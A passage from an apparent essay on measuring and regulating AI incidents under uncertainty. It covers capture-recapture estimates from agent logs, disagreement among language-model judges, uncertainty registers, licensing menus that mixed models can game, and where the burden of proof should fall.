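Two lists alone are not enough to show how far they depend on each other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* therefore recommends using at least three. An experiment with AI agents shows how much the choice of the extra list can matter. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) replayed recorded agent sessions while shutting down the software that delivered two logs, one from the agents and one from the servers they used. Because the outage affected both logs, they lost many of the same actions. Theodoro knew the true number of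 actions in each run, which was between 316 and 353.

With only the two logs, the 95% interval contained the true number in 10 of 277 runs, and the estimate was on average 54 actions too low. When Theodoro added a record of the final state (the changes and messages the actions left behind), the interval contained the true number in 269 runs. Another 23 runs had technical faults, mostly from a slow or sleeping laptop. Counting them all as failures would lower the success rate from 97% to 90%, too close to the 90% target to show that the method had met it.

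The final state helped because an outage in the logging software could not erase it. For incident reports, the nearest equivalent is probably a list from the affected organisations. Hugging Face, for instance, detected the July breach without help from OpenAI. But an extra list does not guarantee a reliable estimate. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that left no trace in the final state. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, and it was barely wider than before, so an analyst could not have detected the problem from the result.

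When officials have no good second list, they can still publish a range. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) suggests bounds that widen with the share of incidents that may have gone unreported. If a company reports four incidents and officials believe it reports between 20% and 80% of them, the estimated total is between five and 20. Allowing for chance as well widens the range to about 1.4 to 51. This range is uncomfortably wide, but it reflects the uncertainty in the count, and better information about reporting would help officials more than a more precise figure.

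### When judges disagree

More data cannot settle what counts as an incident. The two best-known public databases of AI incidents define the term slightly differently, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). A regulator can at least show how much the count depends on the definition by reporting clear and disputed cases separately, for example "four clear, three disputed".

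Automated judges might help to find the disputed cases. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, describes software in which several language models score the same chatbot answer against legal criteria such as transparency and data protection. Most systems of this kind average the scores or take a vote. Dussert instead treats disagreement as a sign that the rule may be unclear, and sends the answer to a person if the variance of the scores exceeds a threshold:

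σ² = average of (each judge's score − mean score)²

Scores of 0.80, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.90 have a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the software would probably accept them. If the last judge gave 0.20 instead of 0.90, the standard deviation would rise to about 0.27 and a person would probably have to decide. A regulator could use the same method on incident reports by asking several models whether each event meets the legal definition.

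Dussert tested four small models as judges on 49 cases with an answer key. Averaged over three orderings of the questions, the judges agreed with the key between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time, on yes-or-no questions where random guessing would score about 50%. Changing the order of the questions cut one judge's agreement on data protection from 77.5% to 52.5%. The weakest judge gave reasons that fitted its scores 93% of the time but was still wrong on almost half the questions. With about ten cases per criterion, the margin of error for a single criterion is between 15 and 30 percentage points. Larger models may do better, but Dussert did not test any.

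The study also does not test its central idea, that judges disagree on the cases human experts find unclear. Judges might disagree because one of them is bad at the task, or agree because they share a mistake, much as Theodoro's two logs lost the same actions. It is therefore reasonable to have a person review the cases where judges disagree, but a regulator that used such judges should also have people check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, because agreement is a weak reason to skip review.

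### Keeping a register of doubts

Some doubts don't fit into an interval at all. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes that safety researchers keep an "uncertainty register", a regularly updated list of their assumptions, known gaps and possible failures. With it would come a statement of the remaining risk and of what evidence would prove the researchers wrong. Navaie wrote this for research papers, but a company could attach a similar register to its yearly incident count:

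| Doubt | Current evidence | What would change the estimate | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring may miss incidents | It found 12 of 20 planted tests | A new round of tests | March |
| Contractors may not report | No reports from three of five contractors | Interviews with their staff | April |
| Definition of "deceptive" is unclear | Two of seven cases disputed | Guidance from the state | When published |

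This is much more useful than a general disclaimer, but Navaie's small surveys suggest that researchers rarely go beyond one. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, nine discussed limitations seriously. In a separate review of eight influential papers, none scored above zero for structured accounting of uncertainty. Navaie scored most of these papers alone and did not choose the eight at random, so the results are only indicative.

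A register is easy to fake. A company could list 50 trivial doubts, or copy last year's list and change the dates. Navaie therefore adds random spot checks and a lottery that selects some important claims for independent verification. If a regulator checked one register in ten each year, a company that invented its planted tests would have a 10% chance of facing questions in any one year, and about a 41% chance over five years. Whether that deters anyone depends on the penalty. Navaie accepts that a rich organisation could still produce a convincing but empty register, and describes the scheme as an unvalidated proposal.

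A candid register can also hurt the company that writes it, because a rival that has more doubts but lists fewer will look safer. Regulators should therefore penalise companies for omitting known doubts, not for the number they list.

### Which rules finite evidence can enforce

Uncertainty also limits which rules a regulator can enforce. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask under what conditions a regulator that sees only a sample of a model's behaviour can keep every non-compliant provider out of a market without losing any compliant ones.

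In this licensing model, a provider pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence from the regulator's menu. The licence determines how much the provider can earn, up to a cap, based on how its AI model performs on the sample. Providers know their own AI models better than the regulator does. With a good menu, every non-compliant provider expects to earn no more than the fee and stays out, while every compliant provider can find a licence from which it expects to earn more than the fee.

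Each model has an evidence distribution, which gives the probability of each result the regulator might observe. Singh and colleagues prove that a good menu exists if and only if the non-compliant distributions form a credal set, which is a closed and convex set. A set of distributions is convex if it contains every random mixture of any two of its members, and closed, roughly, if it includes its boundary.

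Many sensible rules fail this condition. Suppose a hiring model must be more than 70% accurate for men and for women. A provider has two models that each fail this requirement, and chooses between them by coin toss for each applicant.

| Model | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women | Meets the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 90% | 60% | No |
| Second model | 60% | 90% | No |
| Coin toss between them | 75% | 75% | Yes |

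No menu of licences can keep out both failing models and still admit an honest single model with 75% accuracy for each group. Suppose the fee is 15 and some licence pays the coin-tossing provider 16 on average. That 16 is the average of what the licence would pay the two failing models separately, so at least one of them would earn 16 or more and enter the market by itself. To keep both out, the regulator would have to turn away the mixture too. It would then also turn away the honest model, because the evidence from the mixture and the honest model looks the same.

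Singh and colleagues regard the mixture as a way around the rule, since the provider has not improved either model. Each applicant still faces a model that is poor for one sex, so a regulator that wanted a model that works for everyone does not have one, although the provider can fairly say that men and women both get 75% accuracy on average. Checklists that require a provider to pass every item have the same weakness, because a mixture of two models that fail different items may pass them all.

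A regulator could also ban all mixtures of non-compliant distributions. In the hiring example, with equal numbers of men and women, this would require an average accuracy above 85%, which would exclude an honest model that scored 84% for both groups. Alternatively, the regulator could set a minimum for average accuracy alone. If the minimum were 70%, the first model would pass with an average of 75% despite its poor results for women.

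The theorem is about incentives and assumes that providers calculate their expected profits correctly. No current AI law uses licences like these, and a finite sample will seldom contain the catastrophes that are the main focus of frontier laws. Anyone drafting a rule with several minimum standards can still use the result to check, before adopting the rule, whether two failing systems could pass by taking turns.

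### Who should bear the doubt

Where a workable menu exists, Singh and colleagues build it from statistical tests that assume the provider is non-compliant unless it supplies strong enough evidence to the contrary. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, as in one of their experiments, a simple test of this kind could wrongly pass a non-compliant provider at most 6% of the time (15/250). Most enforcement starts by assuming compliance, and the choice of starting assumption matters most when there is little evidence.

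Suppose a rule allows at most five incidents per million agent hours.

| Record | 95% interval per million hours | If the regulator must prove a breach | If the company must prove compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 incidents in 1 million hours | 1.1 to 10.2 | Not proved | Not proved |
| 30 incidents in 10 million hours | 2.0 to 4.3 | Not proved | Proved |
| 12 incidents in 1 million hours | 6.2 to 21.0 | Proved | Not proved |

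Critics worry that publishing intervals gives everyone an excuse to do nothing. The company in the top row could say there is no cause for concern because its true rate may be as low as 1.1, although the rate may equally be twice the limit. Officials therefore need to decide in advance what they will do when an interval includes the limit. Without such a rule, they will probably wait for better evidence, which favours the company.

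Companies can also benefit from keeping their evidence imprecise. When the regulator must prove a breach, a company gains by recording fewer hours, just as the company in Burnat and Davidson's simulation gained by shrinking its sample. Requiring the company to prove compliance gives it a reason to collect more evidence, because imprecision then counts against it. But this also gives it a stronger reason to hide incidents, because each one raises the upper end of the interval. Shifting the burden of proof to the company therefore works only alongside penalties for concealment and independent tests of incident detection.

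Having to show a low incident rate is also hard on small developers. By the rule of three, a new company with no incidents in 100,000 agent hours can show only that its rate is below about 30 per million hours. To show a rate below five per million, it would need 600,000 hours without an incident, which it can't accumulate without permission to operate. A limited release that expands as the evidence improves would be fairer than a ban.

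For the rarest and worst harms, no company could meet the burden with counts alone. Showing that a catastrophe happens less often than once in 100 million agent hours would take about 300 million hours without a catastrophe. Lin and colleagues describe the same difficulty with self-driving cars, where proving a difference in severe crashes takes hundreds of millions of miles. Navaie argues that a safety claim should have stronger evidence when the possible failure is more severe or harder to reverse. For catastrophic risks, that evidence has to come mostly from adversarial tests, inspections and knowledge of how the safeguards work.

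The burden of proof should probably also depend on what the regulator wants to do. Before fining a company, the state should have to prove the breach, or it will sometimes punish bad luck. When a company wants permission to release a more dangerous system, it is reasonable to make the company prove its case, because it will profit from the release and controls most of the evidence. An inspection does much less harm than a wrongful fine or a release that should have been refused. For the company with four incidents in a million hours, an upper limit of 10.2 is weak grounds for a fine, but it is a good reason to inspect.
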